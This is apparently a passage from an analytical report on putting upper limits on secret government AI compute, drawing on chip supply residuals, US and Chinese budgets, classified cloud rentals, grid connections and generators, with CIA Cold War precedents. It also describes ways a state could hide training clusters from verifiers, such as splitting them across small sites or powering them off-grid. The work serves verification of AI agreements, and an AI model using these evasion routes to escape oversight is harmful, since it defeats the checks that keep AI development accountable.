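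The supply of components offers a better check. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that leading accelerators use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading designers consume. Subtracting their use from total output gives a second residual, one stage earlier in production, which would include a government's custom chips along with everyone else's. Like any small difference between large numbers, this residual is sensitive to errors in either one. It would also miss chips with ordinary memory made on an older process in a domestic factory, although a government that relied on such chips would need more of them, and more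 electricity, for the same computing capacity.

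## What secret budgets can and cannot buy

An agency that orders its own chips from a factory may not appear in any vendor's accounts, but it still has to pay for the chips. Many governments keep their agencies' purchases secret but publish the agencies' total spending. Dividing that total by the price of computing hardware gives an upper limit on how much the state could have bought, regardless of who made the chips or where they are now.

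Secret budgets are hard to use as a bound on AI compute because AI hardware is cheap next to a large country's secret spending. With chips as efficient as those in Building 3 at Omaha, 100,000 H100e need 71 MW of IT power. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 million per megawatt for servers and networking, they cost about $1.8 billion, which is less than the United States spends on intelligence every week. An agency can also rent its computing, and its budget then includes the rental fee but not the cost of the chips.

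### What the United States publishes

The US government divides its intelligence spending into two programs. The National Intelligence Program (NIP) covers the intelligence community as a whole, including the CIA. The Military Intelligence Program (MIP) covers work by the armed forces and defense agencies that supports tactical operations. The government publishes a single total for each program, called the topline, but keeps its contents secret. The law requires the Director of National Intelligence to disclose the NIP appropriation within 30 days after the fiscal year ends on September 30. No law requires the same for the MIP, but the Pentagon has disclosed totals going back to 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on intelligence budgets.

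The recent toplines, in billions of dollars, are:

| Fiscal year | NIP | MIP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 65.7 | 24.1 | 89.8 |
| 2023 | 71.7 | 27.9 | 99.6 |
| 2024 | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025 | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| 2026 | 81.9 (requested) | 30.9 | 112.8 |
| 2027 (requested) | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

Most of these figures come from *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a table kept by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The 2026 MIP appropriation comes from a Pentagon release of October 30, reported in Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The 2026 NIP figure is the amount requested, which may be slightly low as an upper limit, since Congress gave the NIP 7% more than requested in 2023 and 6% more in 2024.

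ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives the same $81.9 billion as the year before, but *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for itself), gives $50.0 billion, 62% above the 2026 appropriation. The department gave no reason for the increase and said it would release no other figures for the program.

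The regular defense budget also contains secret money. In 2025 the Pentagon requested $89.9 billion for line items labeled "classified programs", or 10.6% of its discretionary request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on classified funding. The money was in three kinds of account, any of which could fund a computing cluster. An agency might buy a cluster with procurement money, build one with research and development money, or rent one with operation and maintenance money, which pays running costs. The Congressional Research Service warns that its total may leave out classified programs that budget documents do not label as classified.

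The classified research line was $34.0 billion in 2024, according to the Department of Defense's *FY 2026 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2025). The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) lists $35.3 billion for 2025, $37.2 billion for 2026 and a request of $58.7 billion for 2027. Requests are a poor guide to later figures, though. The Pentagon had requested $43.9 billion for 2026, 18% more than the amount later listed.

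The classified defense lines overlap with the intelligence toplines, so adding them together would count some money twice. For more than sixty years the Air Force's budget has included "pass-through" money that other agencies, many of them in intelligence, spend. It came to $45.1 billion in the 2025 request, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* puts the 2027 request at about $52 billion. The magazine also found that the classified budgets of the Air Force and Space Force would rise from $54.6 billion to $74.3 billion in 2027. That $19.7 billion increase is close to those in the MIP ($19 billion) and the classified research line ($21.5 billion), so all three may be largely the same money.

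Adding the classified defense lines to the intelligence requests gives $191.5 billion for 2025. This counts some money twice, so the true total of the two must be lower, and the sum can serve as an upper limit on it. The sum leaves out the nuclear weapons laboratories, which get their money through the Department of Energy.

### What China publishes

China announces a single total for national defense, which was 1.78 trillion yuan (about $246 billion) for 2025. It publishes no total for intelligence, and the defense budget does not include the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency.

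Most outside analysts believe China's official defense budget omits a good deal of military spending, such as some research and the paramilitary police. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China spent $314 billion in 2024, when the official budget was around $230 billion. The Pentagon estimated $330 billion to $450 billion for the same year. The highest well-known figure is from Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who put China's military spending in 2022 at $711 billion, about three times the official total.

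Part of the gap comes from adjusting for purchasing power. A yuan buys more of a Chinese soldier's time than the exchange rate implies, so it makes sense to scale up the Chinese budget when comparing the two armed forces. It makes much less sense for AI hardware, because a Chinese agency buying Nvidia chips pays at least the world price, and more if it buys from smugglers. To estimate an upper limit on imported chips, an analyst should therefore add the spending that China leaves out of its official budget but convert it at the market exchange rate.

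### From a topline to a number of chips

The calculation multiplies each year's topline by the share that goes to AI hardware, adds up the years in which the government could have bought chips that are still in service, and divides by cost:

IT power = sum over years of (topline × share for AI hardware) ÷ cost per gigawatt

Analysts usually divide a budget by Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt for a complete site, or $26 billion for servers and networking alone. Neither figure includes electricity or staff to run the site. Leaving out these running costs keeps the estimate an upper bound, because a government that pays them can afford fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the same cost to every year because the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time. When only total facility power is known, the figure to use is about $30 billion per gigawatt.

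The table below applies the formula to the US intelligence toplines for 2022 to 2026, which total $510 billion. The shares and the five-year service life are assumptions. The last column uses the lower divisor and Building 3's 0.71 kW per H100e.

| Assumed share for AI hardware | Spending over five years | IT power at $38 billion per GW | IT power at $26 billion per GW | H100e at $26 billion per GW |
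|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 billion | 0.67 GW | 0.98 GW | 1.4 million |
| 10% | $51 billion | 1.3 GW | 2.0 GW | 2.8 million |
| 100% | $510 billion | 13 GW | 20 GW | 28 million |

Only the bottom row doesn't require guessing the share, but its estimate is too high to be useful. It gives 28 million H100e, more than all the accelerators sold worldwide through the end of 2025 combined. The 5% and 10% rows look more reasonable, but they depend on assumed shares that nothing in the published totals supports.

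Hardware for 100,000 H100e costs $1.8 billion, or less than 0.4% of five years of US intelligence spending. To rule out a stock that size from the budget alone, an analyst would have to show that less than one dollar in every 270 went to AI hardware. To rule out 30,000 H100e, which might be enough for a secret copy of a recent commercial model, the analyst would have to show that the share was less than about one dollar in 900.

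Accounting for when the chips were bought lowers these numbers, because chips bought in 2022 were much less efficient than later ones. Suppose 5% of each topline went to complete new sites at $38 billion per gigawatt, and the sites had Building 1's efficiency for 2022 to 2024, Building 2's for 2025 and Building 3's for 2026. The total would be about 490,000 H100e, with 43% of it bought with 2026 money. If all the money had bought Building 3's chips, the total would be 940,000. The lower figure is an estimate rather than an upper limit, because agencies generally have three years to commit procurement money and two to commit research money, so some of the 2024 budget could have bought 2026 chips.

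For China, the chip count gives a tighter limit than the defense budget does. At $26 billion per gigawatt and Building 3's efficiency, 5% of one year's official budget would buy about 670,000 H100e, and 5% of the Pentagon's high estimate would buy 1.2 million. The same share of Eaglen's $711 billion would buy 1.9 million, slightly more than the central estimate for all accelerators in the country at the end of 2025. China's armed forces could not have spent that much on AI chips without taking nearly all of the country's supply.

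The price could also be lower than $26 billion. That figure reflects what commercial buyers pay, including the chip designer's profit, and El Capitan's cost suggests that governments sometimes pay less. An agency that designed its own chip would avoid the designer's profit but would have to pay for the design. Lower prices would let the same budget buy more chips, so a 30% discount on everything would raise the limit by 43%.

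### Evidence on the share

The best public evidence of what is inside a US intelligence topline is more than a decade old. In August 2013 the Washington Post published parts of the NIP request for that year, which Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked. The leaked total of $52.6 billion matches the request that ODNI lists for 2013. (After automatic cuts across the government, the agencies actually got $49.0 billion.)

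The Post divided the spending of the five largest programs, about $45 billion in all, by purpose:

- Collecting data, including satellites and human sources, took about $22 billion, or nearly half.
- Management, facilities and support took between $12 billion and $13 billion.
- Processing and exploiting the data took about $6 billion.
- Analysis took about $5 billion.

The request listed about 107,000 employees across the intelligence community. Assuming each cost $150,000 a year, staff accounted for around $16 billion, or 30% of the total, spread over all four purposes.

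Computers would mostly have come under processing, which was about 14% of the five programs' spending. That money also paid for analysts' software, satellite ground stations and the people who run them, so the hardware in that category must have been a good deal less than 14%. But some computers were probably in the support category. The NSA's budget had $1.6 billion for processing and $5.2 billion for management, facilities and support, and a new data center could plausibly have been in either. A cautious upper limit therefore counts both categories, about 41% of the five programs' spending, which rules out little more than the agencies having spent most of their money on computers.

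The split has probably changed. The request dates from 2012, before anyone spent significant sums on training large AI models. The NIP has since grown by about half in cash terms, and the new money can go to purposes that barely existed in the old budget.

That growth suggests another way to set the share. Suppose every program that existed in 2021 kept its money, and everything above the 2021 total of $84.1 billion went to AI hardware. From 2022 to 2026, the amounts above that level add up to $89 billion, or 17% of total budgets over those years. That would have bought 2.3 GW at $38 billion per gigawatt, or 3.4 GW at $26 billion. This estimate is surely far too high, because rapidly rising wages and prices would have absorbed much of the increase. But it isn't a strict ceiling, since agencies can also cancel an old satellite program and spend the savings on GPUs. Its advantage over simply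 assuming 10% is that readers can examine the assumption behind it and reject it if they disagree.

In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War requests $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", or 3.2% of its total request of $1.45 trillion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the $46.0 billion would build 1.2 GW, enough for 1.7 million H100e at Building 3's efficiency. The department wants to replace what it describes as fragmented GPU clusters, bought ad hoc, with a shared system that the government mostly owns. The plan includes a central training facility, regional centers near military commands in the United States and abroad, and small computing units in containers. The details of a separate $2.4 billion request, called "AI-Enabled Deterrence", are classified.

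The $46 billion request equals about 40% of the whole 2026 intelligence budget, although it belongs to the wider defense budget and not all of the money would go to secret work. An analyst who assumed in 2025 that the Pentagon would spend a few percent of its intelligence budget on AI hardware would have badly underestimated its plans. If existing clusters really are small and scattered, the share spent on AI hardware in the past was probably low, and limits based on 10% of past budgets are very loose.

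The department might not get the money it requested, however. The request is for "mandatory" funding, which Congress provides through separate legislation rather than its annual spending bills. Congressional Research Service (2026) lists AI among the priorities that the department wanted to fund this way. In its own annual bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion mandatory request into regular funding, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. At least $9.4 billion of that is for missile defense. Until Congress settles the rest, the full $46 billion should be included in an upper limit for 2027 but not in an estimate.

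### How far budget inference can miss

The most famous error in estimating secret budgets concerned prices. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union published a single figure for defense, about 17 billion rubles a year in the 1970s, which Western analysts did not believe. The CIA made its own estimate by counting Soviet divisions, ships and missiles, estimating what each would cost in the United States, and converting the dollars to rubles.

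In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the military's share of the Soviet economy, from 6–8% to 11–13%. Its estimate of Soviet defense spending in 1975 rose to 50 to 55 billion rubles, about three times the official budget. The estimated number of weapons hardly changed. Most of the increase came from new evidence about the prices Soviet factories charged for weapons, which showed that the arms industry was much less efficient than the CIA had assumed.

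Estimating a limit on AI compute from a budget requires the opposite conversion, from money to hardware, and an error in the price distorts the result just as much. Someone in 1975 who knew the true Soviet budget but used the CIA's old prices would have inferred about twice as many weapons as the country had. Nvidia's chip prices are far better known than the ruble cost of a Soviet missile was. Chinese hardware is a closer parallel, because nobody outside knows what a Chinese agency pays for a Huawei chip or how much of the price the state has already covered through subsidies to the factory. If subsidies halve the price, the same budget buys twice as many chips, and the subsidy may be in an industrial budget that analysts left out.

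The episode also shows that official budget totals can be far too low. The Soviet figure was about a third of the true one, so a limit calculated from it would have been invalid whatever share or price the analyst assumed. US totals are more trustworthy because Congress appropriates the money and a deception would require many participants. For China, the safe course is to use the highest outside estimate whose methods hold up to scrutiny.

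### When the agency rents

Governments increasingly don't have to buy their own chips, although everything so far assumes that they do. In a classified cloud region, a company raises the capital and the agency pays only for what it uses. The CIA began doing this on a large scale in 2013, when it gave Amazon a ten-year cloud contract worth up to $600 million. In 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle with a combined ceiling of $9 billion.

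Companies have since announced much larger investments. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 GW of capacity, and planned to start building in 2026. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, 1.3 GW would cost $49 billion, close to Amazon's total. Amazon's planned investment is more than five times the ceiling of the Pentagon's shared cloud contract and slightly more than the department's whole request for sovereign AI infrastructure.

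Amazon said it would spread the 1.3 GW over its Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, a region for sensitive but mostly unclassified work, so not all of it will be used for classified work. Because Amazon did not give the split, an upper limit has to assume that all of it could be. At Building 3's efficiency, 1.3 GW would support 1.8 million H100e. If Amazon fills the sites with chips as efficient as those projected for Omaha's Building 5, it would support about 6.5 million.

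How much of this would appear in a budget depends on the rental price. Press reports in 2025 put OpenAI's contract with Oracle at $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 GW, or around $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, a government could rent a gigawatt in the first year for about a third of the cost of building one. An analyst who divided that year's spending by the $38 billion construction cost would count only about a third of the compute.

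Over five years, buying gives an agency more capacity than renting. An agency that spends $1 billion a year on rent has steady use of about 75 MW. If it spends the same money on complete sites for five years, it has about 130 MW at the end, or 190 MW if it only has to buy servers and networking. A five-year limit based on purchases is therefore high enough to cover steady renting at commercial prices, as long as the analyst applies it to all of the agency's spending. A limit based on the procurement account alone would miss the rent, which is likely to be under operation and maintenance.

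Short rentals are more of a problem. A training run might last 100 days. At the same rate, $1 billion would rent about 270 MW for that long, well above the 190 MW that five years of purchases would provide. With Building 3's efficiency, 270 MW is about 390,000 H100e. A cloud company would want a longer commitment before setting aside so much hardware, and the work would have to run in buildings approved for secret data. But a company that already has a large classified region could let one agency use most of it for a few months, and the fee would be small relative to an intelligence budget.

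A company can also charge less than the full price, or nothing. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Amazon announced up to $1 billion in cloud credits for US intelligence agencies. At $13 billion per gigawatt per year, $1 billion of credits would cover 75 MW for a year, or about 106,000 H100e. The agencies will presumably use much of the credit for storage and ordinary computing, and cloud companies usually count credits at list prices, which are higher than the bulk rate. Even so, the credits could pay for an amount of compute that a limit is supposed to rule out, and they would not appear in any appropriation.

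Amazon's other announcement that day was a Secret Cloud for companies that do classified work. A defense contractor that trains a model there would pay Amazon and recover the cost in the price of what it sells to the Pentagon. A budget line for a drone or a radar could then include rented AI compute that its name doesn't mention.

### Whose chips are they?

Renting is a bigger problem for the residual from sales records. If Amazon installs 1.8 million H100e in government regions, total sales and Amazon's holdings rise by the same amount, so the residual doesn't change. But the government gains the use of computing capacity equal to more than half of the 3.36 million H100e that other owners outside China held at the end of 2025.

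To limit what the government can use in secret, an analyst needs to add the companies' chips back in:

Chips available for secret work ≤ residual + chips in classified cloud regions + other company chips that a government could use under secret contracts or take over

Analysts can hope to measure only the second term, using announcements like Amazon's and the power and cooling of the sites. The third has no natural limit below the country's entire commercial stock. US law already allows the government to put its defense orders ahead of a company's other orders. In China, state-owned telecom operators rent out AI computing commercially, so even the line between company and state is unclear.

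Some arrangements are hard to assign to any term. In July 2026 CoreWeave said it would run its AI cloud for US intelligence and defense agencies inside sealed facilities approved for classified intelligence. Its partner, the defense contractor Leidos, will handle accreditation, security and integration with the agencies' work, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026).

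The accounting depends on who buys the GPUs. If CoreWeave does, they belong with its other chips, and the agencies' budgets show a service fee. If Leidos or an agency buys them and CoreWeave supplies only software and expertise, they are in the residual, and somebody's budget includes the purchase. The estimate goes wrong if an agency owns the chips but CoreWeave counts them in the operating capacity it reports to investors. An analyst would then subtract government chips as CoreWeave's, and the residual would be too low even as an upper limit on the chips the government owns. The Pentagon's sovereign AI request raises the same question, because part of the money is for capacity that contractors will own and operate.

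Buildings are harder to reassign than chips, and a site's power and cooling limit how much hardware it can hold, whether that hardware belongs to Amazon, a contractor or the CIA. An analyst can use those limits to bound classified compute if they know which sites to include. Maps are becoming less useful for identifying those sites, because the Army has begun offering companies land on its bases for data centers with their own power supply.

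## What grid connections and generators reveal

A computing site cannot use more electricity than it receives from the grid and generates for itself. An analyst who knows the capacity of a site's power supply can therefore put a ceiling on its IT power without knowing what is inside the building. The ceiling is often well above actual use because owners build in spare capacity, and it may be too low if the analyst overlooks a generator.

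### From the power line to the chips

Electricity for a large site usually arrives on a high-voltage transmission line, whose capacity is roughly:

Line capacity in MW = 1.73 × voltage in kilovolts × current in thousands of amps

Too much current overheats a power line's conductors, so lines with thicker conductors can carry more. A 115 kV line rated for 600 amps can deliver about 120 MW, and a 230 kV line with the same conductors can deliver twice as much. Lines can exceed their rating in cold or windy weather, which cools the conductors. Satellite images show a line's route and towers, and taller towers usually mean a higher voltage. In most US states, a utility needs a regulator's approval to build a major line, and its application normally includes the voltage and the reason for building.

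Transformers in the site's substation step the voltage down. A transformer often has several ratings. For example, one that can carry 30 MW without fans might carry 50 MW with the fans running. An upper limit on the site's power should therefore use the highest rating. Satellite images show how many transformers a substation has and roughly how big they are, and grid filings sometimes give the ratings. A utility contract may also state the most power the customer can take, but the utility and customer can change that limit without building anything.

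Many sites also have generators. In the United States, a gas turbine or a large diesel engine generally needs an air-pollution permit, which lists the size of each unit. Exhaust stacks, fuel tanks and gas pipelines are visible from above.

Commercial operators commonly install enough backup generators to carry the whole facility, plus a few spares, so forty diesel units of 2.5 MW each suggest a facility of about 100 MW. A government site could be larger than its generators suggest, because a training run can resume from a saved copy after a power cut, and the government might back up the cooling and storage but not the AI servers. An upper limit on the site's power should count backup generators as extra supply, since the owner could physically run them all the time. Doing so would be conspicuous, because running 20 MW of diesel generators for 100 days takes more than 3 million gallons of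 fuel, or about four tanker trucks a day.

The batteries, switches and cables that carry power to the servers would give the tightest limit of all, but they are indoors. The analyst has to work from the supply outside:

IT power ≤ (grid capacity + on-site generation − other loads) ÷ PUE

Grid capacity is the smaller of what the lines can carry and what the transformers can carry. For an upper limit, the analyst uses the highest plausible values for grid capacity and generation, and the lowest for other loads and PUE.

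### A worked example: an invented base

Suppose a military base has a substation that its utility describes as 100 MW. The base has 20 MW of diesel backup, and its housing, hangars and workshops draw 30 MW on average. An analyst who ignores the diesels and assumes a PUE of 1.3 gets (100 − 30) ÷ 1.3, or 54 MW of IT power. With chips as efficient as those in Building 3 at Omaha, that could run about 76,000 H100e.

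The base could exceed this figure. Utilities often rate a substation by what it can still deliver after one transformer fails. This substation has three 50 MW transformers, so it can deliver 150 MW when all of them are working. The ordinary loads might also fall to 15 MW on a mild night, and a well-designed computing center could have a PUE of 1.1. The table applies these changes cumulatively, one at a time.

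| Assumption | Calculation | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | (100 − 30) ÷ 1.3 | 54 MW | 76,000 |
| Count the spare transformer | (150 − 30) ÷ 1.3 | 92 MW | 130,000 |
| Count the diesel generators | (150 + 20 − 30) ÷ 1.3 | 108 MW | 150,000 |
| Use the lowest ordinary load | (150 + 20 − 15) ÷ 1.3 | 119 MW | 170,000 |
| Use a PUE of 1.1 | (150 + 20 − 15) ÷ 1.1 | 141 MW | 200,000 |

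The spare transformer affects the limit most. Failing to subtract the ordinary loads would raise the final limit by only 10%. Checking the power supply upstream of the substation can tighten the limit somewhat. If a single 115 kV line with a capacity of 120 MW feeds the substation, the third transformer cannot deliver its full share, and the limit falls to 114 MW, or 160,000 H100e.

The base might also use far less power than it could. If the utility sized the substation for growth and the base draws only 60 MW, its IT power is about 23 MW and the limit is six times too high. Commercial sites also draw less than their capacity. In the central scenario of *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), the very large facilities that serve cloud and internet companies draw 58% of their electrical capacity on average,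 and the other scenarios range from 48% to 70%. At those rates, capacity overstates average use by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. A site that only trains models would probably run closer to its maximum.

An electricity bill would show how much power the base actually uses. That puts an upper bound on how much computing the base did, but not on how many chips it has, since some may have been idle. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose estimating the number of operations from a site's energy use, though they expect coarse measurements to catch only large violations.

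A training run is easier to detect in monthly electricity data than in annual data. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 12 MW of IT power for 100 days, or 29 GWh. If the hypothetical base normally averages 30 MW, it uses 263 GWh a year, and the run adds about 11% before cooling. A hot summer or a new hangar might explain that increase. On a monthly bill, the same run would raise consumption by 40%, which is much harder to attribute to other causes.

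### The photograph of the Urals grid

The CIA used power lines to study secret sites in the 1950s, and it later had a chance to check one of its results. *The Decryption of a Picture*, a formerly secret 1967 article by Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked in the agency's Nuclear Energy Division, describes the work. The division wanted to know how much power three Soviet atomic sites in the Urals consumed, because a plant's output of bomb material is directly proportional to the electricity it uses. Kyshtym made plutonium, Verkh Neyvinsk enriched uranium, and nobody in the West knew what the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura did.

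The Soviet Union treated information about electricity in the Urals as secret, and censors checked every article on the subject. The CIA's only serious accounts of the whole network were two intelligence reports written for the German general staff in 1944. The agency's economists tried to estimate how much power the region generated and subtract ordinary consumption, much as an analyst today subtracts known owners' chips from total chip sales. CIA managers doubted that this would ever produce reliable figures.

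In August 1958 Lowenhaupt's colleague Charles Reeves found a photograph in *Ogonëk*, a Soviet picture magazine. It showed the control room in Sverdlovsk from which dispatchers ran the Urals grid. A diagram of power stations, substations and the lines between them stretched across one wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges. But Reeves had once controlled the flow of power around Boston from a similar room.

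Reeves started with a long panel in one corner of the diagram. The pattern of lines leaving it matched a Soviet trade journal's drawing of a hydroelectric station near Perm, which had 24 small generators. Soviet publications also reported where that station's lines went, so Reeves could name the substation at the other end, and then the next. Some of the guesses could be checked by counting generators. A British delegation had visited two of the region's power stations in 1957 and seen five generators at one and eight at the other, the same as the number of symbols on the panels Reeves had matched to them.

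Reeves took three months to understand the picture and two more to work out its implications. By his own count, he used 103 items from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 reports from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs. Cameras on reconnaissance balloons had also photographed the strips cleared through the forest for power lines, and the width of a strip suggested how many lines ran along it.

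Reeves traced a power line that was missing from the photograph. A Soviet book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals described a 102-mile line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad from there and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant. A balloon recovered from the sea off Iceland then showed that the line bypassed the one large industrial city on the way. The big power station at Nizhnyaya Tura therefore existed to supply the two atomic sites.

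In April 1959 Reeves estimated that Verkh Neyvinsk was supplied with 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, about half of what the American enrichment plants at Oak Ridge used. His estimates were 150 MW, plus or minus 30%, for Kyshtym and up to 100 MW for Nizhnyaya Tura. That July a U-2 spy plane photographed the region, though clouds hid Kyshtym. The photographs showed that the Verkh Neyvinsk estimate was only about 10% too high. They also confirmed the layout of the substations at Nizhnyaya Tura, which turned out to be a site for making and storing nuclear weapons.

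The U-2 photographs also confirmed Reeves's reading of the dots on the substation panels. At first he could not tell whether they stood for transformers, which would have indicated capacity, or only for switches. He decided they were switches and calculated the power from the lines and generating stations instead. If he had taken them for transformers, his capacity estimates would have had no basis.

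This precedent is encouraging, but it rests on one numerical check, which was itself based on photographs rather than a meter reading. The CIA also already knew where the plants were, and the target was enormous. *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, a later CIA study based partly on satellite photographs, put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW, so Verkh Neyvinsk alone would have used about 15% of it.

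Even at Reeves's precision, a large secret cluster could share a plant's supply and stay within the error. For a 1,000 MW plant, a 15% error is 150 MW, which could power about 210,000 H100e at Building 3's efficiency.

### One large site or twenty small ones

Two proposals for verifying AI agreements reach opposite conclusions about power, although they have the same lead author. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that verifiers should track chips and not rely on finding data centers, mainly because distributed training lets several sites work on one model. A state could divide 100,000 H100s among twenty data centers. Each would hold 5,000 chips and need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart consider this demand too small to expose a secret site. They think a government determined to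 cheat would divide the work even if doing so made a training run 30% more expensive.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful, because a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines. Public satellite images already show the lines that serve aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which have similar demands. A government could bury the lines, but digging the trenches would be slow and also visible. They rate power monitoring as very useful for international verification at 10,000 H100e and above, and assign it no value at 1,000 or below.

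Both arguments can be right, because they concern different sizes of site. The disagreement is over whether a cheating state would put its chips in one place. In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that distributed training would work well on a large scale, and Scher and Thiergart themselves called its future unclear. But a verifier who relies on transmission lines has to assume that it won't work, which is risky when setting an upper limit.

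Chip improvements also make power monitoring less useful every year. The 6 MW for 5,000 H100s is 1.2 kW per chip. The same computing capacity needs 3.6 MW of IT power at Building 3's efficiency, and would need only 1 MW at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Omaha's Building 5 in 2028. A stock of 100,000 H100e would then fit on 20 MW. Scher and colleagues' threshold of 10,000 H100e corresponds to roughly 10 MW with the original H100, and better chips don't make lines and transformers easier to see. If 10 MW is the smallest load that a verifier can reliably detect, the largest cluster that could escape notice grows from about 10,000 H100e to 50,000 at Building 5's projected efficiency.

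A 6 MW supply proves that an identified site is small, however the state has arranged the rest of its chips. Setting an upper limit for a whole country is harder, because the analyst also has to account for sites that nobody has found.

National electricity statistics are too coarse to fill that gap in a large country. Guidi and colleagues' figures imply that the United States uses about 520 GW on average, so a cluster of 100,000 H100e drawing 71 MW would account for 0.014% of the total. American utilities lose around 5% of their electricity in the wires, more than 300 times what the cluster would use. In a country that averages 1 GW, the same cluster would account for 7% of national demand, which the government would have trouble hiding.

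### Other users of steady power

A load of 10 MW that hardly changes between day and night is unusual for an office building but normal for a data center. In 2023 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated with 70% confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this estimate was probably too low, because it missed many Chinese facilities and many that companies run for their own use.

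The old worldwide count is clearly out of date, but nobody seems to have published a newer one. Guidi and colleagues identified 403 hyperscale data centers operating in the United States alone between May 2024 and April 2025, with a mean capacity of 39.9 MW and a median of 36 MW. Judging by International Energy Agency figures, the list covers between 56% and 82% of the electricity that American hyperscale sites use.

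The owner of any of these buildings could hide AI chips there, because replacing ordinary servers with accelerators doesn't change the grid connection. At a PUE of 1.2 and Building 3's efficiency, the median site could hold about 42,000 H100e, perhaps enough for a secret copy of a recent commercial model.

Facilities other than data centers also draw a lot of steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, which averages 75 MW each, and the largest draws up to 500 MW. Mines are an especially good disguise for AI data centers because they are also buildings full of chips that run day and night, and several mining companies have openly converted sites to AI. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and some large hospitals and universities draw steady power too.

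An analyst can rule out some candidate sites with other evidence, such as ore deliveries and metal shipments at a smelter or patients at a hospital. But each site that the analyst cannot rule out adds its full capacity to the national limit. Two average-sized mines add 150 MW, enough to power about 190,000 H100e at a PUE of 1.1.

### Power that never crosses the grid

On-site generators are the most serious problem for an upper limit based on grid records, because they can make it too low. A data center with its own power plant may need no new transmission line and no larger utility contract. Wasil and colleagues suggest that putting the data center inside a power plant would be an even simpler evasion, because its electricity would never pass through a customer's meter. Most large fossil-fuel plants in the United States report their hourly output to the Environmental Protection Agency, so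 an analyst could compare what a plant generates with what reaches the grid, though a government hiding a data center could falsify the report.

Scher and Thiergart also consider naval reactors as a power source, and estimate their outputs at tens to low hundreds of megawatts. The US Navy has at least 100 of them. Much of a ship's power normally goes to its propellers, so using it for a data center might take considerable engineering, but no utility would have a record of that power.

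In November 2026 the US Army offered companies 25-year leases on land at nine bases, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). Companies can propose a power plant with or without a data center, but the Army will reject bids for a data center alone. *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (J News Network, 2026), a report from a small Ohio news site, adds that the Army prefers isolated campuses suited to Top Secret work. Bids are due in January 2027, so none of these projects has been built.

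If a company built a 300 MW gas plant on the invented base, the ceiling on IT power would rise from 141 MW to 414 MW, or about 580,000 H100e. An analyst who used only grid records would calculate (150 − 15) ÷ 1.1, or 123 MW, and could underestimate the ceiling by a factor of more than three.

The Army's plants will probably have visible grid connections, because their commercial owners will want to sell spare electricity and each plant must be able to restore power to its host base within an hour of a blackout and sustain it for at least 14 days. But the capacity of a plant's grid connection shows how much power it can export, not how much a nearby data center consumes. Air permits are more useful because they cover the generators, although US law lets the president exempt federal facilities from air-pollution rules for national security reasons.

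Microreactors burn nothing, so they have no exhaust stacks to count. Designers intend many of them to run for years without refueling, so there are few fuel deliveries to watch. A microreactor usually produces 20 MW or less, and 20 MW is enough for about 25,000 H100e. Wilden (2026), in *US Army selects 5 companies to deploy microreactors at military installations*, reports that the Army's microreactor program has $2.2 billion in federal funding. The Army has also conditionally chosen three developers for commercial power projects, some of them nuclear, at six installations, according to Patel (2026), in *Army Selects Three Developers for Commercial Power Projects at Six Installations*.

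On-site generation is also spreading to bases that have no data center. Cook reports that new Pentagon rules will require most US military bases to be able to run on their own for at least three months. The same equipment can power a base for three months while the grid is working, which frees the entire grid connection for computing. Three months is nearly long enough for a 100-day training run. An analyst who subtracts the base's ordinary loads from its grid capacity would then underestimate the power available for computing.

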